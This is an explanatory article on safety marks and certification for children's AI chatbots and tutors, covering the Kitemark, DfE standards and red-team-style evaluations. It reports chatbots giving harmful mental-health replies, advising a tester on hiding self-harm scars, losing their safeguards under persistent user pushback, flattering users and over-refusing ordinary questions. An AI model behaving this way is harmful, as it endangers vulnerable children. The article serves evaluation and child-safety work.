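# Safety certification and kitemarks for consumer and children's AI products

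## What a safety mark is and who stands behind it

A safety mark is a logo or label used to tell buyers that a product has met a stated safety standard. British people often call any such mark a kitemark, after the BSI Kitemark, which is owned by the British Standards Institution (BSI) and appears on goods such as smoke alarms and fire extinguishers. A mark usually relies on a written list of requirements, called the standard, and a third-party assessor, which is neither the product's maker nor its buyer. Governments, standards bodies and charities are now building safety mark schemes for the AI chatbots, tutors and talking toys that children use.

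A parent choosing an AI tutor for a nine-year-old, or a soft toy that holds conversations, can compare prices, read reviews and try the product for an evening. These checks will not show how the tutor replies in the third month, when the child is alone and upset and types something about self-harm. No parent can stage enough conversations to find out. The maker is far better placed to know, because it has test results, complaint logs and staff who know which safeguards they left out to save money.

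### When buyers cannot tell safe from unsafe

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained what this kind of gap does to a market, using used cars as his main example. Sellers know whether a car is a lemon (American slang for a bad one) and buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them, the average gets worse, and the price drops again. In the extreme case, nobody trades.

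An invented example shows how this could happen with AI tutors. A carefully built tutor costs its maker £10 a month per child, and a careless one costs £4. Parents would pay £12 for a tutor they knew to be safe and £5 for one they knew to be careless. If they know only that half the tutors on sale are safe, they will pay at most the average, £8.50. The careful maker then loses £1.50 a month on every child, so it leaves the market or cuts its safety work, and parents are left with careless tutors at £5. Careful makers can stay in business here only if they supply more than about 71% of the market. Akerlof counted this as part of the cost of dishonesty: "the loss incurred from driving legitimate business out of existence".

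Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract this problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. A safety mark is another. If parents believe the mark, the careful maker can charge £12 again, and an assessment is worth buying if it costs less than £2 per child per month. But the careless maker would gain £8 per child per month from the same mark, so it has a stronger incentive to get one. The mark therefore helps only if the assessor reliably rejects careless products.

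The argument does not fit AI products perfectly. Many chatbots are free, so the pressure would lower what companies spend on safety, not the price. Large companies also have reputations to protect, which helps somewhat. But the buyer of a bad car finds out within weeks, while a parent may never learn what a chatbot told a child. Reputation and guarantees work poorly for faults that nobody notices, which strengthens the case for having someone check products beforehand.

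### The chain behind the logo

A safety mark starts with a standard, which for a helmet might limit how much of a blow may reach the head. A scheme owner then decides which standard applies, what tests a product must pass and who may use the logo, which it normally controls as a trade mark. A certification body assesses the product and issues the certificate.

One organisation can have several of these roles. BSI publishes British standards, owns the Kitemark and assesses products for it through a subsidiary. Where the roles are separate, the scheme owner can discipline the certifier. For example, the owner of the food-safety scheme FSSC 22000 suspended BSI's licence from September to December 2017 (FSSC, *BSI Assurance UK Limited suspended for three months*, 2017).

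An accreditation body confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial, but does not examine products such as helmets itself. In the United Kingdom, the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to do this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the rules that each kind of assessor has to follow.

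| Rules | Who has to meet them | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Competence, consistent operation and impartiality |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | How they audit a company's procedures and decide on certificates |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Whether they can produce valid, reliable results |
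| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies such as UKAS | How they assess and supervise the bodies above |

The certificate names the product, the standard, the dates and the scope, which is the set of hazards and features it covers. Scope is easy to overlook and often narrow. One entry in BSI's *Check company, site and product certificates*, an online lookup, covers an internet-connected device for "security of a device against common vulnerabilities" in the home, from January 2022 to the end of 2025. A device with that certificate might resist hackers, but the certification did not assess what it might say to a child.

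After awarding a certificate, the certifier checks whether the product still complies, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it does not. The accreditation body has the same power over the certifier. Buyers can see little of this process, as a recent case shows. On 26 February 2026, UKAS suspended every accreditation of the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products. In its *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026), UKAS said that it does not suspend for minor administrative reasons, and that fewer than 20 bodies were under an imposed suspension, compared with nearly 3,000 accreditations granted. It would not give its reasons for suspending BBA because their contract makes them confidential.

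BBA attributes the dispute to a change of corporate structure in July 2025 meant to bring in outside investment. It first told customers that the suspension had no bearing on its competence. BBA's *Temporary Suspension of UKAS Accreditation* (2026) added, at UKAS's request, that the suspension was relevant to all its work under four standards, including product certification and laboratory testing. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026) still listed BBA as suspended on 26 October, a month before the latest date the suspension could end. Accredited certificates that BBA had already issued stayed valid until their expiry dates. UKAS, at the top of the chain, does therefore act, sometimes drastically, but a buyer could not learn of the suspension from an existing certificate or find out from UKAS what had gone wrong.

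### How a product earns the Kitemark, and how it loses it

The Kitemark is the obvious precedent for a British AI mark, though it did not begin as a safety mark. BSI's forerunner registered it on 12 June 1903 for tramway rails, which were being standardised to reduce the number of sizes. According to BSI, the number fell from 75 to 5. BSI's *Six things you may not know about the Kitemark* puts the reported saving to the industry at £1 million and says the designers formed the kite shape from the letters B, S and V, for "British", "Standard" and "Verification". The General Electric Company received the first licence in 1926. BSI began testing the flammability of children's toys in 1961. In November 2026 it announced that GSK held a Kitemark for every one of its antibiotic factories.

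Because the mark covers such a range, buyers can tell little from the logo alone about what BSI checked. BSI therefore asks makers to print the licence number underneath it, along with the number of the product standard, which identifies the requirements the product is certified to meet.

BSI's *Kitemark Terms and Conditions* (2013) set out how BSI grants a Kitemark licence. BSI first assesses the maker's management system, normally against ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and may visit the factory. Where the scheme calls for type testing, BSI also tests a sample representative of production to show that the product as designed meets the standard. If the maker passes, BSI grants a one-year licence and enters the maker, the standard and the certified models in a public register. The maker pays for the application, the visits, the tests and any retests.

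During the licence, BSI can inspect the maker's premises by appointment, ask for samples, or buy them on the open market at the maker's expense. Buying samples is the most telling check because the maker cannot prepare them. The maker must record all complaints and immediately pass on to BSI any that concern compliance with the standard. It must also give BSI full written details of any change to the product before the change takes effect.

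A maker that breaks the terms can lose the Kitemark in stages. During a suspension, it must stop displaying the mark and take non-compliant products off the market. If it doesn't fix the problem, BSI can narrow the scope of the licence, or withdraw it along with any others the company holds. Where BSI sees a possible hazard to the public, it can order the maker to publish a notice, and if the maker refuses, BSI can publish one itself and charge the maker for it. These are strong powers, but the contract doesn't show how often BSI uses them.

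The public may not find out when a company loses its certificate either. BSI's *Policy certification* (2016), which deals mainly with management-system certificates, commits BSI to making suspensions public through a client directory. An editor's comment, left in the text by mistake right after this commitment, says that the directory shows only active certificates. Anyone who looked up a suspended company would get an empty search result and no warning.

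### The CE mark, which is mostly the maker's own word

The CE mark appears on far more goods than the Kitemark and means something different. European Union law requires it on many kinds of product, from electrical goods to toys, before they go on sale. For most of them the mark is a self-declaration, so nobody outside the company has to examine the product first. The maker works out which rules apply, tests or otherwise assesses the product, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product complies and prints the mark on it. The authorities can demand the file later and order unsafe goods off the market. For some riskier products the law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body. If that body also oversees production, its four-digit number appears next to the CE mark.

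BSI ranks its own testing services in five levels, which helps to compare CE marking with the Kitemark. At the first level, the maker tests a product against its own requirements and makes its own claim. At the second, the maker tests against an industry standard but still makes the claim itself. At the third, a third party confirms the claim. The fourth is third-party certification for access to a market, which includes CE marking when an outside assessor takes part. The Kitemark is at the fifth and highest level because the checks continue after the award. BSI sells all five services and so has a commercial interest in the ranking, but the distinction is real, since a self-declared CE mark may have no backing above the second level.

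### Certificates, ratings and audits

People tend to use "certified", "rated" and "audited" loosely, and in AI the differences matter a good deal.

A product certificate is a third party's formal statement that a particular product meets a standard. One part of children's online safety already has such certification: age assurance systems, the software that checks or estimates a user's age, often by running an AI model on a photograph of their face. UKAS's *Master terms glossary and change mapping ISO IEC 17065* (2026) lists these systems among the things that certifiers assess under the product rules. A planned scheme in England would extend certification to AI in schools.

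A management-system certificate applies to a company rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, and how it keeps records and corrects mistakes. A firm can meet these requirements and still release an AI tutor that gives a child dreadful advice, because the certifier examines the firm's procedures and not the tutor's replies. The certificate is worth having, since sloppy firms probably make more dangerous products, but it is misleading when the firm prints it next to a picture of the product.

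A rating is a published grade that the company need not have requested or agreed to. The American charity Common Sense Media rates the risks of AI chatbots for children in this way. Such raters generally have only the same access to the product as any customer.

An audit is a systematic check of controls or products against set criteria, and it ends in a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims using deep access to unpublished information, such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version of the report, so an audit can give parents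 less to read than a rating does, even when it is much more thorough.

### How a chatbot differs from a crash helmet

Safety certification was developed for manufactured objects, and it suits a crash helmet very well. A laboratory puts a dummy head inside the helmet, drops both onto a steel anvil at a set speed and measures the shock to the head. The helmets in the shop came out of the same mould, so tests on a few samples are good evidence about the rest.

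A chatbot composes each reply afresh, so the same question can bring different answers, and what a child typed an hour ago affects what comes next. A tester can run thousands of conversations and still cover only a small fraction of those that children will have. A tested helmet represents the others because they are physically alike, but tested conversations represent the untested ones only as far as the tester correctly guessed what children would say.

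The product also changes after sale. Its maker can replace the underlying model, rewrite the hidden instructions or loosen a filter overnight, without the parent installing or noticing anything. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks", including when people change how they use a system. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews.

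BSI has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Its Kitemark for internet-connected devices, launched in 2018, requires further rounds of functional testing and simulated hacking after the award, as Computer Weekly describes. That is a closer model for AI than the helmet's certification. But Kitemark holders must ordinarily report every change in advance, which would work badly for a product that its maker alters every week. Either BSI would be reassessing the product all the time or the notices would become a formality.

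A laboratory can reproduce the instant when a helmet fails, but some of the harms people worry about with chatbots build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on an artificial friend. Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI as a risk, under social effects that emerge from use. Each reply might pass a test for harmful content even if hundreds of evenings of conversation together harm the child. To detect that harm, researchers would have to follow real children for months, and by the time they finished, the company would probably have replaced the version they were studying.

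## What a child-safe AI product must do: the written standards

Certifying an AI tutor as safe requires a written standard for what a safe one does. For English schools the main text is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for companies that sell educational software, or edtech, to schools and colleges. The department published a first version in January 2025, calling its contents "expectations", and revised it on 19 January 2026. The standards are guidance, so ignoring them isn't in itself illegal, but several headings overlap with laws on data protection and online safety. In November 2026 the department proposed a certification scheme for edtech, which ministers may make compulsory if few companies join, as Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme*.

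### The thirteen headings

Nine of the thirteen headings cover matters that anyone who buys software for a school would recognise.

| Heading | What the department expects | Constrains mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A clear account of what the product is for and which learners it suits, with evidence for any claims | The company |
| Educational use cases | A choice from eight categories, such as marking, lesson planning or personal tutoring | The company |
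| Filtering | Effective and reliable blocking of harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelt words | The product |
| Monitoring and reporting | Logs of prompts and replies, and alerts to staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses a possible safeguarding problem | The product |
| Security | Protection against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and prompt bug fixes | Both |
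| Privacy and data protection | Privacy notices that children can follow, and an assessment of the risks of handling their data | The company |
| Intellectual property | No commercial use of pupils' or teachers' work, such as training a model on it, without permission | The company |
| Design and testing | "Sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users, and again before each new version | The company |
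| Governance | A risk assessment, a complaints procedure and open policies on safety decisions | The company |

The revision tightened some of these requirements. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a maker could meet the filtering requirement with a separate filter on top of the AI product. The department now expects the filter to be built in, so that a school buys a complete system. Before activating the product, the maker must also obtain and confirm the contact details of the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection.

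The other four headings were new in 2026, and they deal with harms that a word filter would miss.

In its standards on cognitive development, the department wants to prevent "cognitive offloading", where a product does pupils' thinking for them. An AI tutor should begin with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also detect and report offloading, for instance when a pupil pastes text into an answer box or accepts an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of the answer. The developer must publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates.

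Under the heading on emotional and social development, makers must not present the software as a person. A product should avoid "I think" and use phrasing such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". Names and avatars that suggest a personality are acceptable only in short, clearly marked role play, such as practising French. The product should not draw pupils into talking about their feelings or tell them "You can trust me". It must have default time limits, including a hard limit that ends the session and locks the pupil out until a teacher or administrator resets the limit.

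The department says products should detect signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", sudden increases in use at night and repeated refusals to end a session. The product should then direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the safeguarding lead. The developer should involve child mental health experts and publish a crisis protocol.

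The rules on manipulation apply to tools for teachers as well as pupils. They prohibit flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt as a motivator and invented peer pressure, such as telling a pupil that classmates have already finished. Products also may not use biased wording to steer users towards paid options or prolong sessions to raise revenue.

The department described the 2025 version as focused on outcomes and said it did not prescribe how to reach them, but the new headings specify even individual phrases. An assessor can search a transcript for "I think" in seconds. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies suspected in January 2026 that many tools already in schools would fail, because companies build them on general-purpose models tuned for flattery and quick answers.

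### Filtering: what "effectively and reliably" leaves open

Blocking harmful content is about the easiest of these requirements to test. An assessor asks for something harmful and sees whether the product supplies it. But the standard says the product must "effectively and reliably" prevent access to harmful or inappropriate content, and an assessor could not pass a product on that wording alone.

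The first thing missing is a numerical limit on how often a filter may fail. Suppose 100,000 pupils use a tutor, and each types something it should block five times a year. A filter that works 99% of the time lets through 5,000 harmful replies a year, and one that works 99.9% of the time lets through 500. A vendor could call either filter effective and reliable. The assessor also needs a limit on wrongful refusals, because a filter that blocks everything prevents all harmful replies but makes the tutor useless. If the same pupils each ask 500 ordinary questions a year, a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of them turns away 500,000 questions, including some from pupils studying contraception or the Holocaust.

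The department wants filtering to vary with age, risk and special educational needs, but it sets no age bands and leaves makers to state whom their product is for. If a maker states a range of 7 to 16, an answer about sexual health that suits the oldest pupils may be wrong for the youngest. The UK's Children's Code, a statutory code on how online services handle children's data, divides childhood into five stages, with breaks at 6, 10, 13 and 16. An assessor could adopt these stages and test each one separately.

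Testing a product against the standards also requires a procedure. Someone has to write the test prompts, decide how many should be in slang or in Polish, and set the length of each conversation, since the department expects filtering to work throughout. Someone has to grade the replies, and two graders may disagree about whether a frank answer on dieting encourages an eating disorder. The tests have to run through a school account on both phones and laptops, because the standards cover both.

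A rule that an assessor could apply might be (with invented figures): for pupils aged 10 to 12, in 3,000 scripted conversations of at least 20 exchanges each, the product must never describe a method of self-harm, must supply other prohibited content in no more than three conversations, and must refuse no more than 30 of 3,000 ordinary curriculum questions. Two assessors applying this rule would be checking the same thing, though how much confidence the result deserves is a statistical question.

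The UK Safer Internet Centre already accredits the filtering systems that schools use, so these requirements are not unusual. The Centre says that accreditation is "not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test and review what they have bought (quoted in Powell, *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*).

### Emotional dependence: a harm with no agreed measure

The department also wants developers to "take every action possible" to reduce the potential for emotional dependence. Much of what it asks for under this heading can be tested. A tester could pose as a lonely twelve-year-old over thirty sessions and check that the product never claims to have feelings, never pleads with the child to stay, and suggests talking to a teacher or a friend. But the standards require time limits without saying how long they should be, so on the wording alone a maker could set the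 hard limit at six hours.

A more serious problem is that these tests examine the product and don't measure whether children become dependent on it. The forbidden phrases are the department's best guess at what causes attachment, and the guess is sensible. But a tutor could avoid all of them and still become what a lonely pupil turns to each night, and another could say "I think" in every reply and do no harm.

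To measure dependence, the assessor would first need a definition that separates it from heavy use. A pupil who spends two hours a day with a maths tutor in the month before exams is probably revising. The definition might be based on whether children become upset when they lose access, or start to see less of their friends. The assessor would then need a comparison group, because lonely children may seek out chatbots and would look isolated whether or not the product had made them so. Someone would also have to choose a threshold. If 2% of pupils show signs of dependence after a term, against 1% of similar pupils who used a different tutor, it isn't obvious whether the product fails.

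Age bands matter more here than in filtering, because a six-year-old may believe the voice is alive. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 British parents of under-16s, only 46% thought their child could tell an AI from a human (BSI, *Growing up in a digital world*, 2026). The figure reflects parents' opinions rather than a test of the children, but it suggests that one rule for all ages would suit few children.

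Schools will at least hold some relevant data. The standards require products to record how long each pupil uses them, watch for repeated greetings and personal disclosures, and notify the safeguarding lead of patterns that suggest dependence. An assessor could learn a lot from a year of these records across fifty schools. But under the same heading, the standards also require makers to keep only the minimum data, restrict it to authorised staff and use it only for monitoring and safeguarding. It is debatable whether certification counts as safeguarding, and a certification body that wanted to study dependence would have to settle this with the data protection regulator.

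For now, a scheme could honestly certify that a product lacks certain features thought to encourage dependence, but not that the product doesn't cause dependence. The department's November 2026 consultation doesn't remove this difficulty. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), it would require designs that "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm", and "minimise", like "effectively", sets no threshold.

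The department seems to know that the wording needs more detail. With Oxford University, it invited the public, including children, to submit imagined examples of products that comply, products that fail and "edge cases" where the answer is unclear. The *Call for Submissions* from AIEOU, the university's group on AI in education, opened on 14 September 2026, almost eight months after the revised standards came out, and closed on 16 October. Such examples help assessors as past cases help judges, but they don't supply a failure rate.

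### What the other standards certify

A mark on a children's AI product could also be based on any of several older standards, most of which constrain what the company does far more than what the chatbot does.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, covers only a company's processes. The firm decides which of its activities to include, assesses the risks, and selects controls from a list in an annex, giving reasons for any it leaves out. The firm could decide, after a well-documented risk assessment, to accept some emotional dependence among its users.

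IEEE 2089, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2021, deals more directly with children. It builds on principles from the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, and sets out steps for designing an age-appropriate digital service, such as recognising that some users are children, considering their rights and capacities, and writing terms they can understand. These are also requirements on process, but designers must carry them out for a particular service, so the results should be visible in the product. The standard does not specify which replies a chatbot may give.

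The certification criteria under the Children's Code cover both a company's management and its product. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, approved them in July 2021. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Technical Requirements for Age Appropriate Design for Information Society Services* (2021) require senior managers to publish a policy on children's best interests and to review their data protection system at least once a year. In the product itself, privacy settings must be high by default, with location tracking off, and a service must offer something like a pause button so that children can take a break without losing their progress. A company that advertises its content as suitable for a given age range must also have systems to make sure that it is.

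The criteria apply only to the processing of personal data, which leaves gaps for chatbots. For example, they forbid a company to use a child's data to reward longer play, but a chatbot could flatter every child in identical words without using any personal data. A broader duty to identify and address risks of mental harm might cover such a chatbot, though an assessor would again have to decide how much flattery is too much. Online counselling services for children are outside the scope. According to the ICO's *Age Appropriate Design Certification Scheme (AADCS)*, the approval is still valid but under review because of a data protection law passed in 2025. ForHumanity lists its rival scheme, the *Children's Code*, as awaiting the regulator's approval. That scheme lets the audited company decide which of its systems the auditor will examine.

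The Digital Futures Commission, a research project on children's digital lives, proposed ten criteria for certifying edtech, and Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong (2023) explain where each came from in *How do our EdTech certification criteria emerge*. The first is full compliance with the Children's Code. Most of the rest also concern data: consent for the use of biometrics, a way for families to correct errors, a clear separation between facts about a child and a computer's inferences, limits on research using pupils' data, and equal protection in any linked service. These are mainly duties on the company, though some affect how the product works. The eighth criterion requires up-to-date, peer-reviewed evidence from independent experts that the product benefits learning. The Department for Education asks makers to support whatever claims they make, so a maker can comply by claiming little,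 whereas the Commission would refuse to certify a harmless product that didn't help children learn. None of the ten criteria covers what a chatbot says to a child.

Good company procedures do not reliably produce safe products. The best evidence on this for schools comes from the EDDS Institute, which audited ten widely used edtech platforms between September and December 2025 and reported to Parliament's Education Committee. Companies typically showed compliance through documents and policies, and in several cases could not show that the corresponding safeguards worked. Some technically robust systems, meanwhile, belonged to companies with poor governance. The sample was small, the institute did not name the companies, and it has an interest in finding that more auditing is necessary because auditing is its business. Still, its finding fits the difference between the two kinds of standard.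 A process certificate assesses a company's procedures and a product test assesses the product itself, so a children's product needs both.

### Who gets to decide what is safe enough

The scope of these standards depends a good deal on who wrote them. A data protection regulator can approve only criteria about data, and researchers who had spent three years on the governance of education data wrote criteria about that. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which sells certification against the Children's Code criteria, drafted those criteria itself before the ICO approved them.

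The Department for Education consulted more widely. Slides in its *Generative AI in Education* (2026) describe a literature review, expert interviews and a ministerial roundtable with technology companies before the first version, then discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils before the second. The edtech firm Avallain was one of the companies that took part, according to its business director in Vidal (2025), *UK’s Generative AI*. Pupils asked for a "schools mode", and Davies, whose organisation reported on the discussions, traces the rule against giving final answers to that idea.

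Companies have good reason to be on the committees that write these standards. They know how often their filters fail and which fixes would make a model refuse harmless questions. They also hold logs of what children type, which outsiders mostly have to guess. A committee without that knowledge may demand something no current product can do, such as recognising every sign of distress, and companies will soon claim to comply anyway. Engineers can also warn that a banned phrase will be easy to remove without changing the behaviour behind it.

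Critics object to letting companies define acceptable harm partly because of their incentives. BSI, which held a roundtable of officials, companies and charities in July 2026, reported that commercial incentives often reward keeping children engaged more than keeping them well. Participants compared child safety with cybersecurity. A company adopts a security standard because a breach would hurt the company, but much of the harm to a child costs the company nothing. Even voluntary promises meet with similar suspicion. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* reports that some observers wanted more than the safety commitments Microsoft announced for its school AI. Some New York parents have been demanding a moratorium on classroom AI since 2025.

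There is also a reason for a public body to set the standards even if companies mean well. An engineer can establish that a filter fails once in a thousand attempts, and a psychologist can estimate what a failure does to a ten-year-old, but neither finding settles whether that failure rate is acceptable. That is a judgement about which risks other people's children should bear, and a public body answerable for it is better placed to make it than the firm that pays for the fix. Children should be heard too, but consultations tend to reach older children rather than the youngest users, who have the most to lose from a bad rule. An Oxford workshop on the standards, for example, was for pupils in Years 12 and 13, who are mostly 16 to 18.

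When a standard sets no threshold, companies end up deciding for themselves whether they meet it. In a table titled *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI*, the software firm 2Simple marks its own teachers' tool "Aligned" under design and testing, based on internal testing and feedback from schools. It also marks the tool "Aligned" on cognitive development, emotional development and mental health, with the note "Not applicable", since pupils don't use it. Oak National Academy's *AI in education* presents its lesson-planning assistant as exceeding the standards. Both products may well be good, but without a published pass mark, schools can't tell whether such claims are justified.

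BSI wants standards to play a larger role here, including for products well beyond the classroom. Its August 2026 paper calls for safety by design, meaning that companies assess and reduce foreseeable harms to children before release, as toy makers have to, rather than waiting for evidence of injury. It proposes a fast-track chatbot standard, free to read, with minimum expectations on safeguarding, testing, honesty about a chatbot's persona and handing a conversation over to a human. BSI will also consider a certification programme with a trust mark. The programme would bring BSI business, but the paper acknowledges that standards alone are unlikely to change much unless regulation or purchasing rules give companies a reason to adopt them. One participant wanted a blunt rule that "if you don't meet these standards, then children can't use your platform".

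## How a chatbot is tested and what a pass shows

To turn a written standard into a test, an assessor has to choose which risks to test, pose as a child, hold the conversations, judge the replies and decide how many bad ones amount to a fail. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result. *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, by Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, lists five questions that the field, including the Institute, has not settled: who validates the standard, whether a stand-in behaves like a real teenager, whether testers are using the real product, whether anyone can trust the judge, and what a parent should do with the score.

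Four recent tests show how much the methods vary. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates teenagers who talk to chatbots about their mental health. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulates six people in suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers. Most of that team work for Singapore's media regulator. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) uses researcher-written questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* applies a public child-safety benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, to 11 popular apps.

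| Test | Ages played | What the testers talked to | Size | Conversation length | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | 13–17 | 18 AI models | 32,555 conversations | Up to 20 exchanges | An AI model, checked against clinicians |
| Liao and colleagues | Teenagers and adults | Six public products in eight configurations | 960 conversations | 20 turns | An AI model, using definitions that experts reviewed |
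| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 13 AI models | 500 basic questions and 100 longer scenarios | One or five exchanges | An AI model, not calibrated against experts |
| KORA | 10–17 | 11 public apps | 1,144 conversations | Short | An AI model |

### Choosing the risks

KORA starts from a fixed list of 26 risks and uses an AI model to generate scenarios for each risk and age group. Arif and colleagues took their questions from online posts in which parents and teachers described what children ask, then rewrote them in a child's words. For *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, some drawn from their own cases, and a second clinician reviewed each one.

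The Youth AI Safety Institute writes a new test plan for every product. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers first ask the company for information, list every feature that needs testing, and draw on expert advice and real conversations between children. They pay special attention to five severe harms, including help with self-harm, sexual exploitation and disordered eating. A custom plan can cover a feature that only one product has, but it makes products harder to compare than a fixed list does.

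Whichever approach the assessor takes, someone has to write a rubric that defines a good reply. Torney warns that such a rubric can look thorough and still be "one team's judgment calls". Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether they agreed with each definition in the team's rubric. At least five accepted nearly all of them, but only four accepted the definitions of "early signs" of risk and of a chatbot "substituting professional care". This kind of check shows that specialists find the categories sensible, but researchers would need data on what happened to children afterwards to show that the flagged replies harm them.

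Even an obvious criterion can pass dangerous replies. A rubric that rewards any mention of an adult, for example, would pass a reply that sends a child to the person who may be harming them. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% explicitly named an adult who was not involved.

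### Posing as a child in the real product

Researchers cannot ethically test a chatbot by asking distressed children to confide in it, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) gives as a reason for simulating them. Usually an adult or an AI model plays the child. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) opened three accounts as 13-year-olds and typed 20 prompts into each, about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. It then sent all 60 prompts directly to the underlying model 20 times, which produced 1,200 replies. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such studies, reports that 44% of replies to the self-harm persona were harmful.

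Scripted prompts cannot respond to what the chatbot says, so newer tests use an AI model that plays the young user and improvises. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians set the facts and aims that the model worked from in each scenario. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. Three people rated 100 messages from Arif and colleagues' simulated child and found that 70% were clearly childlike, 26% had minor faults and 4% did not sound like a child. These checks are useful, but no teenagers reviewed the *SAFE-Teen* messages, and KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk to AI as children do.

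Test results also depend on the account used. Staff at the Youth AI Safety Institute set up accounts with a specific age and, where possible, turn on the protections the product offers at that age. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to a parent and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI offers to notify parents in "limited high-risk situations", but no notifications arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes test conversations of up to an hour that triggered no notification.

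Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a certifier would fail the feature after testing it with new accounts but might pass it with older ones. In the same assessment, accounts registered to adults did not switch to the teen version in many days of testing, even after the tester claimed to be 13. A child who gives a false date of birth may therefore never use the version the certifier tested.

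Many researchers test the underlying model through its API, an interface for programmers, instead of using an account. This is cheap and fast, but it leaves out the filters, hidden instructions, memory and parental controls that a company adds to its product. These additions can make a large difference. Mock and colleagues ran their scenarios with and without a short instruction telling the model that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that safety came first. Across the 18 models, the failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. Arif and colleagues found that stating the child's age raised scores by an average of 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

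Testing the underlying model alone can make a well-built product look worse than it is. It can also miss faults that the maker has added, such as a companion character designed to keep users talking. For this reason, both KORA and Liao and colleagues tested the public versions, but sign-ups and limits on automated use make such testing slow. KORA held only four conversations per risk with each app.

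### Short and long conversations

The simplest test is one question and one reply, and chatbots do best on it. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, testers often got suitable answers when they stated a problem plainly in a single message. When signs of trouble emerged gradually in longer conversations, the chatbots missed them or drifted off topic. One tester received advice on hiding scars from self-harm. The assessment gives no failure rates, but other researchers have since measured the difference.

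*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that open-source models gave safe replies 85–100% of the time in the first turn. Under persistent pressure from the user, that rate fell to as little as 15% at the deepest point of the conversation. These models would have done well on a test that used only single questions.

Conversation length alone may not be the cause, because a user who keeps talking often also keeps pushing. *SAFE-Teen* separates the two more cleanly. When the chatbot refused a request, Mock and colleagues copied the conversation up to that point and gave each copy a different reply. The teenager accepted the refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. The copies were identical before the reply, so the difference in results was due to the reply. Without the safety instruction, pushing back raised failures by 11.8 percentage points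 on mental health diagnosis, 9.7 on medication advice and 11.9 on help with substance misuse. When the teenager turned down a suggestion to seek outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. The instruction reduced the increase on emotional dependence to 1.6 points but left most of the increase on diagnosis.

Conversations with younger children seem to go wrong in another way. Arif and colleagues found that quality fell by up to 0.96 points on the five-point scale over five exchanges, mainly because the models became less supportive and resorted to generic refusals, not because they produced more harmful content. Stating the child's age improved the replies but did not significantly slow the decline. An assessor who counts only harmful content would miss this decline, even though a flat refusal also lets down a nine-year-old who has described trouble at home.

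Test results can depend on what the child reveals as well as on how long the conversation lasts. Liao and colleagues ran each persona twice, once with suicidal thoughts and once with a plan. They flagged each harmful behaviour in a reply and calculated the share of conversations with five or more flags. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that share fell from 23.3% with suicidal thoughts to 10.0% with a plan, which suggests that an explicit plan triggered stronger safeguards. For xAI's Grok 4.3, it rose from 65% to 100%. A certifier who tested only one of these stages would have got a misleading picture of both products.

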